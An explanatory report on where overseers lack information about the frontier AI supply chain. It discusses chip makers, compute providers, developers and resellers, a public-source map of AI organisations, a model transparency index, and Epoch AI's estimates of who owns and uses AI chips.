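# Where information gaps lie in oversight of the frontier AI supply chain

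## Who does what in frontier AI, and what counts as an information gap

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that people build on them. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Many organisations are involved in making and using such a model. Some design or manufacture chips, some run data centres or prepare data, and a small number train the models. Far more buy access to the models and build products on them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes this supply chain as a network of organisations in which an "upstream" party provides something that a "downstream" party needs for its own AI work.

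Regulators, other government bodies and independent analysts have to assess this network without building AI themselves. These overseers may want to know who is training a powerful model and on whose machines, or what a customer who gets access through several intermediaries is doing with it. An information gap is a fact that an overseer needs but doesn't have.

### From chip to user

Large models run on chips that perform thousands of calculations at once, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia and AMD design such chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that TSMC needs to make them. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Compute providers own or operate the chips in data centres and rent out compute, the computing power for training or running models. The best-known providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft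 Azure and Google Cloud, which compete with smaller specialists such as Lambda and Nscale.

Data suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor find training material and have people label it. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind then uses chips to train a model on that data. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Training software feeds the model a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Analysts measure the computation used in training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and running the model to produce answers or actions is called inference.

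The developer's staff test the model, and some developers also allow testing by outsiders, including METR, an American non-profit, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Further down the chain, a company may hire an auditor, a law firm or a consultancy to check a system. Brown (2023) calls such firms assurance intermediaries in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Internal use can start before testing ends. The developer's researchers and engineers, and the AI agents they run, can use a model before its release and can keep using one that the company never releases.

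Developers release models in two main ways. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and run it on their own machines. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software communicate with another's. Cloud companies also resell access to other firms' models. A customer may adapt a model by training it further on the customer's own data (fine-tuning) or by training a second model on the first one's outputs (distillation).

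A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Character.AI, a chat platform, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant for Office. The people and firms who use these products are at the end of the supply chain, and they often have little idea which companies supplied the parts.

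### Two ways of combining the roles

Google comes close to filling every role itself. It designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains Gemini and offers it to the public in its own products. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, find that large technology companies are expanding across every input layer of the supply chain. They describe a loop in which control over compute and data helps a firm build better models, whose use generates data for the next ones. But even integrated companies rely on outsiders. Google does not manufacture its own chips, and Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, observed that integrated providers often leave the cleaning and labelling of data to low-paid contract workers abroad.

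Anthropic, by contrast, rents computing capacity. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that it has signed dozens of contracts with former cryptocurrency miners, data-centre start-ups, chipmakers and technology giants. Its commitments for compute and chips, which it largely cannot back out of, come to $895.4 billion through 2045. One planned site in Nueces County, Texas, involves four companies, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by De Andres (2026) in *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider*. Hut 8 is building the data centre, of about 350 megawatts. Nvidia, an investor in Lambda, holds the lease and supplies Lambda with chips. Lambda is to provide the cloud service to Anthropic.

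Anthropic also relies on other companies to sell its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude to their own cloud customers, bill them, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the fee for 2025 at about 16 cents per dollar of these sales. So for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, another company holds the billing relationship with the customer.

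Each hand-over in Anthropic's chain needs a contract and an invoice, and some lead to a press release or a news report. When Google's chip designers supply Google's model builders, no outside party signs anything. An analyst who works from public documents will therefore tend to see Anthropic's rented chain in more detail than Google's integrated one, though Google probably knows its own chain far better than any single party knows Anthropic's.

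### Four kinds of data

Compute use means how much computing power a party uses, where, and for what. Public figures are rarely in FLOP, the unit an overseer wants. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and the press describes the Texas site in megawatts. Converting either figure into FLOP requires assumptions about which chips run, for how long, and how efficiently.

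Model provenance, the record of the data, earlier models and modifications behind a model, is unusually easy to lose. Hopkins and colleagues point out that firms increasingly train one AI system on another's outputs, which carry no dependable mark of their origin. Two different models can produce the same sentence, so the sentence alone does not identify its source. Researchers have proposed watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, but Hopkins and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

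Access covers who can reach the chips, the weights or the running model, when, and on what terms. Questions of access arise when a foreign company rents chips through a subsidiary or a government tester wants a model before its release. Downstream use is what deployers and end users do with a model after it leaves the developer, from drafting letters to breaking into computers.

The table sets out the records that the work at each stage ordinarily produces. Firms differ in what they keep and for how long.

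| Stage | Who holds records | Typical records | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Chip designer, manufacturer | Orders, production counts, shipments, first buyers | Compute use |
| Data centre and cloud | Site owner, compute provider | Leases, power draw, chips installed, customer accounts, hours rented | Compute use, access |
| Data supply | Data collectors, labelling firms | Sources, licences, instructions to labellers | Provenance |
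| Training | Developer | Run logs, total FLOP, mix of data, earlier models used | Compute use, provenance |
| Testing | Developer, outside testers | Version tested, dates, safeguards switched on or off, results | Access |
| Internal use | Developer | Staff and agent accounts, activity logs, chips assigned | Access, compute use |
| Release | Developer | Version history, published documentation, terms of use | Provenance, access |
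| Resale | Cloud company | Customers' names, bills, volume of use | Access, downstream use |
| Adaptation | Deployer, another developer | Starting model, fine-tuning data, changes made | Provenance |
| Deployment | Deployer | Product design, user accounts, requests and answers | Downstream use |
| End use | People and organisations | What they did with the answer, if they noted it | Downstream use |

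### Three kinds of gap

Some facts are never recorded. Brown discusses a proposal that developers should notify all downstream users whenever they change or withdraw a model. This would require a list of those users, but Brown notes that people may download a model and use it without telling its developer. A download site can count copies, but the count doesn't show who is running the model a year later or for what purpose.

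In other cases a party has the information but the overseer never receives it. Hut 8 announced in July 2026 that it had signed a 15-year lease, worth $19.6 billion over its base term, with an "investment-grade customer" that it did not name. The press later identified the customer as Nvidia. On 27 August, Lambda announced $926 million of financing for the benefit of an unnamed customer. Dünya's *Yapay zeka yarışında 80 milyar dolarlık bulut hamlesi*, a Turkish newspaper report on the Texas deal, notes that no official information identifies Lambda's customer as Anthropic, so an outsider cannot connect the financing to the data centre, although the companies concerned know who the customer is.

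A legal duty to disclose can close this kind of gap quickly. A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and the figures above on compute spending and cloud sales come from Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year, so it does not have to publish one yet.

The remaining kind of gap persists after the overseer has the information, because the overseer cannot check it or cannot share it. Brown asks how data protection authorities will verify key details about the use of personal data when developers typically publish such sparse documentation. An authority cannot tell from a short summary of a training set whether the summary is true. Anthropic's prospectus again provides an example of information that a regulator has but cannot share. American law lets a company submit a draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission,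 the market regulator. By 30 September 2026 Reuters was quoting from a copy of Anthropic's confidential filing, and the public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), followed on 26 October. Between those dates, the regulator had figures that outside analysts could get only through a leak.

Each kind of gap needs its own remedy. A duty to report achieves nothing if no record exists. An overseer who already has a document but doubts it needs the power to inspect, or a second source to compare it with, rather than a duty to keep records.

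### Why divided work produces gaps

Writers on technology have long worried about the problem of "many hands", in which it is hard to hold any one person to account for an outcome because many people contributed to it. Earlier writers were concerned with the staff of a single organisation. Cobbe and colleagues extend the problem to chains of separate organisations, each of which controls its own component and passes data to the next. They define accountability as an arrangement in which a party explains its conduct to a body that can impose consequences, so accountability depends on information.

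The central idea in Cobbe and colleagues' work is the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a party cannot see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly and may know whom those firms deal with, but beyond that it may know nothing. Even within the horizon, its knowledge is partial. The developer knows how it trained the model but little about the many settings in which customers use it, while the deployer knows the setting but usually cannot see the model or learn much about its training and testing. A sound risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party in the chain knows enough to make one.

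The chain also changes from one use to the next. In one example, one company's service detects a face in a video, which triggers a call to a second company's service to identify the person, which may trigger a third to log the sighting. It is fully clear which companies took part only once the result exists. A firm that cannot tell who it will have to answer to does not know which records to keep, or in what form, and information that nobody kept is the hardest to recover.

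*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes three reasons why an organisation using an AI product may not learn of a risk from its suppliers. A supplier may know of the risk and not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons, or it may have created the risk without noticing. The risk may also come from the interaction of two suppliers' technologies and appear only when the system is in use. A reporting duty could reveal what the supplier knows in the first case, but it would do little in the other two because the suppliers would have nothing yet to report.

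How a developer sells its model also affects what it can learn about the model's use. Under Brown's scheme, a developer that offers a model only through an API can monitor customers' requests and block some uses, whereas one that hands over the model itself knows less about how it is used and has less control over it. Practitioners' attitudes matter too. Brown cites interviews by the researchers Widder and Nafus with 27 AI practitioners, who readily acknowledged harms but nearly always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with them.

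Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on law, the structure of cloud services and earlier research, and they did not measure how far along the supply chain any real company can see. Anthropic's filing suggests that some parties can see much further than others. The company describes its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and says that they can see its pricing and commercial terms. Amazon rents machines to Anthropic at one end of the chain and bills Claude's users at the other. Cobbe and colleagues anticipated such firms, which they call systemically important. An overseer might learn more from one of them than from dozens of small deployers. Cobbe and colleagues also caution that know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who its customer is, let it see only one or two steps further along the chain.

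When one company owns the whole supply chain, this partly solves the problem of information gaps for that company. But the overseer then depends on that company alone for records, and the company has fewer trading partners whose accounts might contradict its own.

### The case against collecting more

Keeping, sending and reading records costs money. Engineers and lawyers have to prepare reports, and a small deployer has fewer of both than Google. Brown reminds policymakers that the parties in a chain have unequal resources, and that a small business selling to the public may lack the power or access to deal with every risk. A duty can also require such a firm to report facts that only its supplier has. Cobbe and colleagues saw this danger in the draft of the EU's AI Act. A customer that used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended might have had to answer for training and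 testing it had not done. The researchers feared that such customers would claim to comply without doing so. If they were right, a duty placed on the wrong firm produces false records, which are worse than no records because they may mislead an overseer.

Reports can also expose secrets. Rivals could use details of a developer's training data mix, and thieves could use information about where the weights are and how they are guarded. Anthropic even lists its partners' ability to see its prices as a business risk, because it could influence how they allocate compute. But companies can also use claims of secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Brown recounts an Associated Press investigation of an American company that sells gunshot-detection systems to the police. The company treated the workings of its product as a trade secret and withheld internal data even in court cases, so defence lawyers could not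 question the evidence. Confidential reporting to a regulator partly addresses the concern about exposing secrets, but it leaves the regulator with information it cannot share.

There may also be nobody who reads the reports or acts on them. Brown, who favours mandatory transparency, concedes that publishing information does not make anyone act on it, and wants incentives and penalties as well. Cobbe and colleagues doubted that European regulators would have enough staff to supervise what firms declared about themselves.

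These objections apply most strongly to broad duties to report whatever might prove useful, and less to a request for one particular fact that an official would use. Hut 8 had its tenant's name in a signed lease and could have given it to a regulator in confidence with very little effort. A register of everyone who runs a downloaded model would be very burdensome, and the people of most interest to an overseer would be the least likely to sign it.

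## A map of 9,700 AI organisations drawn from public documents

Cen and colleagues mapped about 9,700 organisations to find out how much of the AI supply chain an outsider can reconstruct without special access. Their map, published in November 2026, draws on public material such as companies' partnership announcements, news reports of investments, and suppliers' mentions of well-known customers.

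### How Cen and colleagues built the map

The search started from 36 organisations that provide large models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Huawei and Mistral AI. For each one, a program ran Google searches for every month since November 2022, combining the organisation's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". Some searches covered the whole web and others only TechCrunch, VentureBeat or Yahoo Finance. The program collected at most 60 results per organisation per month and downloaded the pages it could open. The final dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents. Yahoo Finance's main site supplied about 19% of the downloaded pages, TechCrunch 11% and LinkedIn 9%.

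A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 language model went through each document twice and extracted every relationship between two named parties. For each relationship, it wrote a one-sentence description and copied a supporting excerpt. It then labelled the relationship by type (investment, supply, ownership, partnership and so on), direction, and whether the document described it as proposed, established or ended.

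Each organisation in the network is a node, and each relationship is a link between two nodes. A directed link generally runs from provider to recipient, for example from Amazon to Anthropic when Amazon invests in Anthropic. Partnerships usually have no direction.

The raw output contained 15,406 different names, partly because documents refer to the same company in different ways. Merging the variants (DeepMind and Alphabet into Google, for instance) reduced them to about 9,700. Cen and colleagues then dropped every organisation with fewer than three recorded relationships, because language models sometimes invent things and an invented firm is unlikely to appear three times. They also counted repeated reports of the same relationship within a month only once. These steps left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The three-relationship minimum is a sensible precaution, but it removes more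 than half of the organisations, probably including many of the small suppliers and deployers that overseers know least about.

To test the extraction, Cen and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources, checking the article's title, both names, the type and the status. They confirmed all five details for 45 of the 50. One entry wrongly listed a start-up investment as proposed when the article described a completed deal. They could not check the other four because two pages from March 2026 had already disappeared, one had changed, and one was in Russian. One error in 46 checkable entries is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as about one in nine. The test also covers only relationships that the model found, so it does not measure how many the model missed.

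### Which organisations are most central

Network researchers measure centrality, the importance of a node's position, in several ways. The simplest measure is degree, the number of links a node has. Counting only established relationships and excluding links such as regulation and disputes, Google has 1,345 links, Nvidia 1,163, Microsoft 1,031, OpenAI 981 and Anthropic 771. Google also leads on betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. OpenAI comes first on PageRank, which gives more weight to links from nodes that are themselves well connected. Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream of it, at 1,817.

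All fifteen of the organisations with the most links were among the 36 that Cen and colleagues searched for by name. Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data, ranks eighth with 481 links, while the chip manufacturer TSMC, which was not on the search list, is outside the top fifteen. A high rank therefore partly reflects how hard they searched for that organisation, and they acknowledge that the starting list skews all their rankings.

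SpringRank, a score that orders organisations by who supplies whom rather than by how many links they have, places TSMC first among suppliers, followed by the chip designer Groq and several companies that rent out computing power. American government agencies and Uber are near the bottom. This is roughly the order one would expect from what these organisations do, which suggests that the program usually got the direction of the links right.

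### How concentrated the network is

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms each have a 25% share, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one firm has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index rises to 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same value, which is four in the first case and about two in the second.

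The table gives the results for established links between companies.

| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.012 | 83 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 |

Competition authorities normally calculate the index from sales, but here it is based on each company's share of the relationships recorded each month. A contract worth billions counts the same as a small pilot project, and a relationship counts again in every month that somebody writes about it. Microsoft and OpenAI have at least 134 links, because the data include investment between them in all 48 months, partnership in 47 and supply in 39. Hut 8's multibillion-dollar data-centre lease would count as a single link if the press covered it in only one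 month.

Cen and colleagues expect that shares based on revenue would show more concentration. This seems likely for chips. Estimates of who owns the world's AI chips come closer to measuring that concentration because they count hardware.

The starting list affects these figures too. Cen and colleagues note that the equivalent number for models, 28, is lower than the 36 organisations they started from. They take this as a sign that the model business is concentrated and that their coverage of it is fairly good. The second conclusion seems weak, because a search for 36 organisations by name will tend to give those organisations most of the links, however well it covers everyone else. The hardware figure has the same problem, since the researchers searched for Nvidia by name but not for AMD, Intel or TSMC.

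The evidence on whether concentration is increasing is mixed. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is. The share of links held by the top tenth of organisations has risen since late 2023, as has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. But they report that the equivalent number of equal companies, which rises as concentration falls, has also trended upwards.

### What public documents leave out

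In *AI Supply Chains*, an earlier talk about the project, Cen (2025) explained that her team deliberately used only public sources, because knowing which facts outsiders cannot find may help policymakers decide which disclosures to require. She said the team was already finding that confidentiality clauses in contracts hid a lot of information.

The method also misses relationships in which a company doesn't name the other party, because the language model is instructed to exclude any relationship unless it can identify both parties. For example, Hut 8's announcement of its lease could not by itself have produced a link to Nvidia. An overseer might want to know about this kind of deal, where the contract and price are disclosed but the other party is not. A list of these partly identified relationships would be a useful addition to the dataset.

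Other omissions come from the searches. They were in English and used San Francisco as their location, so the map's information on DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance comes mostly from English-language sources. The program could not read pages behind paywalls or logins. Coverage is also thinner for organisations further from the large model providers. A labelling firm in Kenya or a hospital that uses a product built on Claude will appear only if a document about a better-known company or another search result mentions it.

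About 80.1% of the links rest on one document, 11.6% on two and 8.3% on three or more. Most links in a given month therefore have no second source that could expose a mistake. The figures count each month separately, so a relationship supported by one document in May may be supported by another in June.

More documents do not always provide better evidence. In February 2026, 31 documents from 13 publishers covered Nvidia's plans to invest in OpenAI, and they disagreed about the amount. Ars Technica described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, while Yahoo Finance reported that Nvidia was close to a deal for roughly $20 billion. The January 2026 data contain only one document on a Munich court's finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright, but it may well be better evidence than the 31 documents about an unfinished deal.

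### One chain: ByteDance and OpenAI's models

One entry in the dataset describes ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as using OpenAI's language models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. In this supply chain, OpenAI makes the models, Microsoft sells access to them, and ByteDance is the customer.

An analyst could find this entry in seconds, which is an achievement for a dataset built from news stories and press releases. But the entry links OpenAI directly to ByteDance, and Microsoft appears only in the written description. Anyone who counted links without reading the descriptions would miss Microsoft, which probably has the most useful records.

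The entry also leaves out most of what an overseer would want to know:

- Volume: whether ByteDance sends a few thousand requests a month or many billions.
- Purpose: whether its staff use the models to write code, whether a product relies on them, or whether ByteDance uses the answers to train models of its own.
- Present status: whether the arrangement still exists. "Established" means that it existed according to the document, at the time of the document.

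Two other entries in the same small part of the map show how misleading old information can be. In one, Microsoft has exclusive access to OpenAI's technology; in the other, OpenAI offers its models on Google Cloud. Each may have been accurate when written, but they cannot both be true now. Cen and colleagues remove relationships that a document describes as ended, but if a contract expires and nobody reports it, the old entry stays.

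Microsoft could probably determine volume and status from its customer accounts and bills. Purpose is harder to determine because, although ByteDance knows it, Microsoft may have only the licence terms and what it can infer from usage.

### Earlier maps

Earlier maps mostly showed who was in the industry. In the talk, Cen traced them back to 2012, when the investor Matt Turck drew a chart of data companies simple enough to take in at a glance. By 2024, his chart had too many logos to read. The investment firm Menlo Ventures and the research company CB Insights have published similar charts. These charts sort companies into categories but show little about which companies depend on which others.

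Ecosystem Graphs, a 2023 project by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, did record dependencies, connecting models with the datasets, organisations and applications around them. It is therefore more useful than the newer map for finding out what went into a model, but less useful for finding out which organisations deal with each other. Other researchers have traced connections among two million models on the Hugging Face platform, but their work covers only what people upload there.

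*An Evolving AI Supply Chain* (Mulani, 2025) divides the chain more broadly, into data, compute, hardware, critical minerals and capital. Mulani describes mineral production and processing as highly concentrated, particularly in China. The map by Cen and colleagues has no separate category for minerals. Searches that begin with model providers are also unlikely to find many mining companies, so a reader interested in supply disruptions would need both sources.

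### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A map of relationships shows little about how much each developer discloses about its own model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured this for 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Foundation models, which include frontier models, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The map and the index are not fully independent, since Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford worked on both.

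The index has 100 questions, and each company gets a score out of 100. Of the questions, 34 are about the resources used to build the model, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about its distribution and use. The questions include how much compute the final training run used, who provided it, which earlier models the developer started from, and what the five largest government contracts for the model's use are.

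Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) asked companies to submit their own reports. Seven did: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. They used AI agents to help find information and reviewed by hand everything the agents retrieved.

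The average score on the index was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, so the public can find, on average, only about a third of the information the index covers for these well-known developers.

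Companies disclosed least about training data and compute, at the start of the chain, and about the model's use and economic impact, at the end. They disclosed more about tests of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot rule out that a model had already seen the answers.

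The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the large drop since then comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers updated the questions and made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Companies that took part in both years give a better comparison, although they too faced the new questions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

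Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) and energy use. In 2025 it disclosed neither, even though it was one of the three highest scorers.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. In 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions, largely because the researchers had asked them for reports. Wan and colleagues find that companies which prepare their own reports and engage more with the researchers score considerably higher. A low score may therefore partly reflect a developer's decision to spend its time on something else. But a missing report does not fully explain a low score, since Anthropic submitted none in 2025 and still satisfied almost every question that OpenAI did, plus others.

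The index could also be criticised for treating every question as equally important. A company gains as much from publishing its organisation chart as from publishing its training compute, though an overseer would usually care far more about the compute. Wan and colleagues leave open when transparency conflicts with other values and what it costs. The index also measures what companies publish, so a high score does not mean that anyone has checked a company's figures against its internal records.

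The 2025 results are also ageing, because they cover models such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which all have successors. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Stanford's broader annual AI Index was still citing the fall from 58 to 40.

A developer with a perfect score might still not reveal a customer like ByteDance, because the relevant question only requires it to name its five largest enterprise users across the sales channels for which it has usage data. The list would omit smaller customers and any large customer whose usage only the reseller can see.

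## Estimates of who owns and uses the world's AI chips

The map by Cen and colleagues counts relationships, so it cannot show how much computing power anyone has. In three linked datasets, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips companies have sold, who owns them, and how much computing power five leading developers use.

All three datasets use the H100-equivalent (H100e) as their unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the researchers divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

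The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures how much computing a chip could do at full speed, not how much it did. It also suits training better than inference, which depends heavily on memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than an H100 at serving inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on a new index that includes memory and communication between chips, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

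### Chips sold

Chip designers often don't publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a sales estimate based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. A common method is to divide the revenue from a chip by its average price. AMD, for example, disclosed $390 million of sales of its MI308X chip to China in 2025. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $12,000, that comes to 32,500 chips, but a price of $10,000 would give 39,000.

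When the dataset appeared on 8 January 2026, its total was over 15 million H100e, and the chips drew over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The estimate for the end of 2025 is now about 20 million. These totals go out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

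### Chips owned

Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI compute, but Nvidia rarely discloses who bought how many. It says in its earnings commentary that its four or five largest cloud and internet customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts call these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hyperscalers.

Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among the chipmaker's customers. For Meta, it started with financial analysts' estimate that the company accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue, so Meta's share of data-centre revenue was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch thought this unlikely, so it raised the share to about 13%.

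Large customers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and receive a discount d, each dollar buys them more chips than it buys the average customer, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and d is between 5% and 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. This adjustment matters much less than how 2025 sales were divided among the hyperscalers. The researchers had no recent analyst figures for that division and relied partly on their own judgement.

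The evidence is better for a few owners. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. A year later it reported 850 megawatts but no chip count. The researchers calculated from the 2024 figures that each H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1,472 watts. They estimated higher power draws for newer chips and assumed that CoreWeave bought these in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China. This gave an estimate of about 852,000 H100e, including chips awaiting installation. As a check, they calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, which is close to CoreWeave's reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

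To express their uncertainty, the researchers repeat each calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then report the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results. For CoreWeave, this range is narrow, from 811,000 to 866,000.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the total. Google's share squared is 0.0625, which already exceeds the concentration index of 0.054 that Cen and colleagues calculated for the entire hardware part of their map, so their method of counting links hid much of the concentration in chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting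 any smuggled chips.

About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot fully break down, including dozens of smaller cloud companies and many projects backed by national governments. Errors elsewhere in the data can also distort this remainder. On 15 April 2026, nine days after launching the ownership dataset, Epoch AI corrected an error: it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. This had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, which is more than Epoch's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China. The 71% figure dates from the day before the correction. If it used the uncorrected total, the hyperscalers' corrected share would be about 75%.

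### Chips used by developers

Knowing who owns AI chips reveals little about who uses them, because the largest owners rent out chips and the best-known developers rent them. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A hyperscaler may rent a chip to customers, assign it to its own AI laboratory, or use it for a product such as Meta's advertising system. Epoch AI considers it "quite unclear" which of these uses is the largest. Some hyperscalers also rent from others. Meta, for example, has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave.

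Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months may pass before the chips are running in a data centre.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. The last column shows how uncertain each estimate is by dividing the upper end of its range by the lower end.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Upper ÷ lower |
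|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or roughly 30% of the world total, so most AI compute is probably outside these five developers.

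OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time in units of power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. That is a nine- to tenfold increase over two years, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. The 17-fold figure depends on which chips OpenAI was renting, which Epoch also had to estimate.

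For the other developers, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) also relies on spending, analysts' figures and studies of large data centres. It acknowledges that "there is also some guesswork involved" in setting the ranges. The ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Rental deals such as Anthropic's contracts leave more public evidence than transfers within a company.

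SpaceXAI seems to be an exception, since it owned most of the chips it used yet has the narrowest range. But nearly all of its capacity was at two sites in the Memphis area that Epoch tracks. Few other users shared that capacity before 2026, but SpaceX now rents some of it to Anthropic and Google.

### Research, training and inference

Even an exact figure for a developer's chips would not show how the developer used them. When Epoch AI introduced the dataset, it broke down compute by use only for OpenAI. In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development, which includes training, and half to inference for its products. The research and development share was higher in 2024, and most of it went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch sees the same pattern at other developers.

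An overseer mainly interested in new models would want to know about the final training runs and the experiments that led to them. The developer knows how many operations each run took, which experiments failed, and how often chips were idle. It can also move chips from serving customers to research without buying or renting more, and neither sales data nor a lease would reveal the change. Epoch estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

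Compute providers could supply some of the missing information from their own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites work in which software used signals such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested whether the method still works when a customer disguises the workload, and accuracy falls when training is spread across several providers. Detecting training also does not show whether a customer is running a small experiment or training its next main model.

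### Chips smuggled to China

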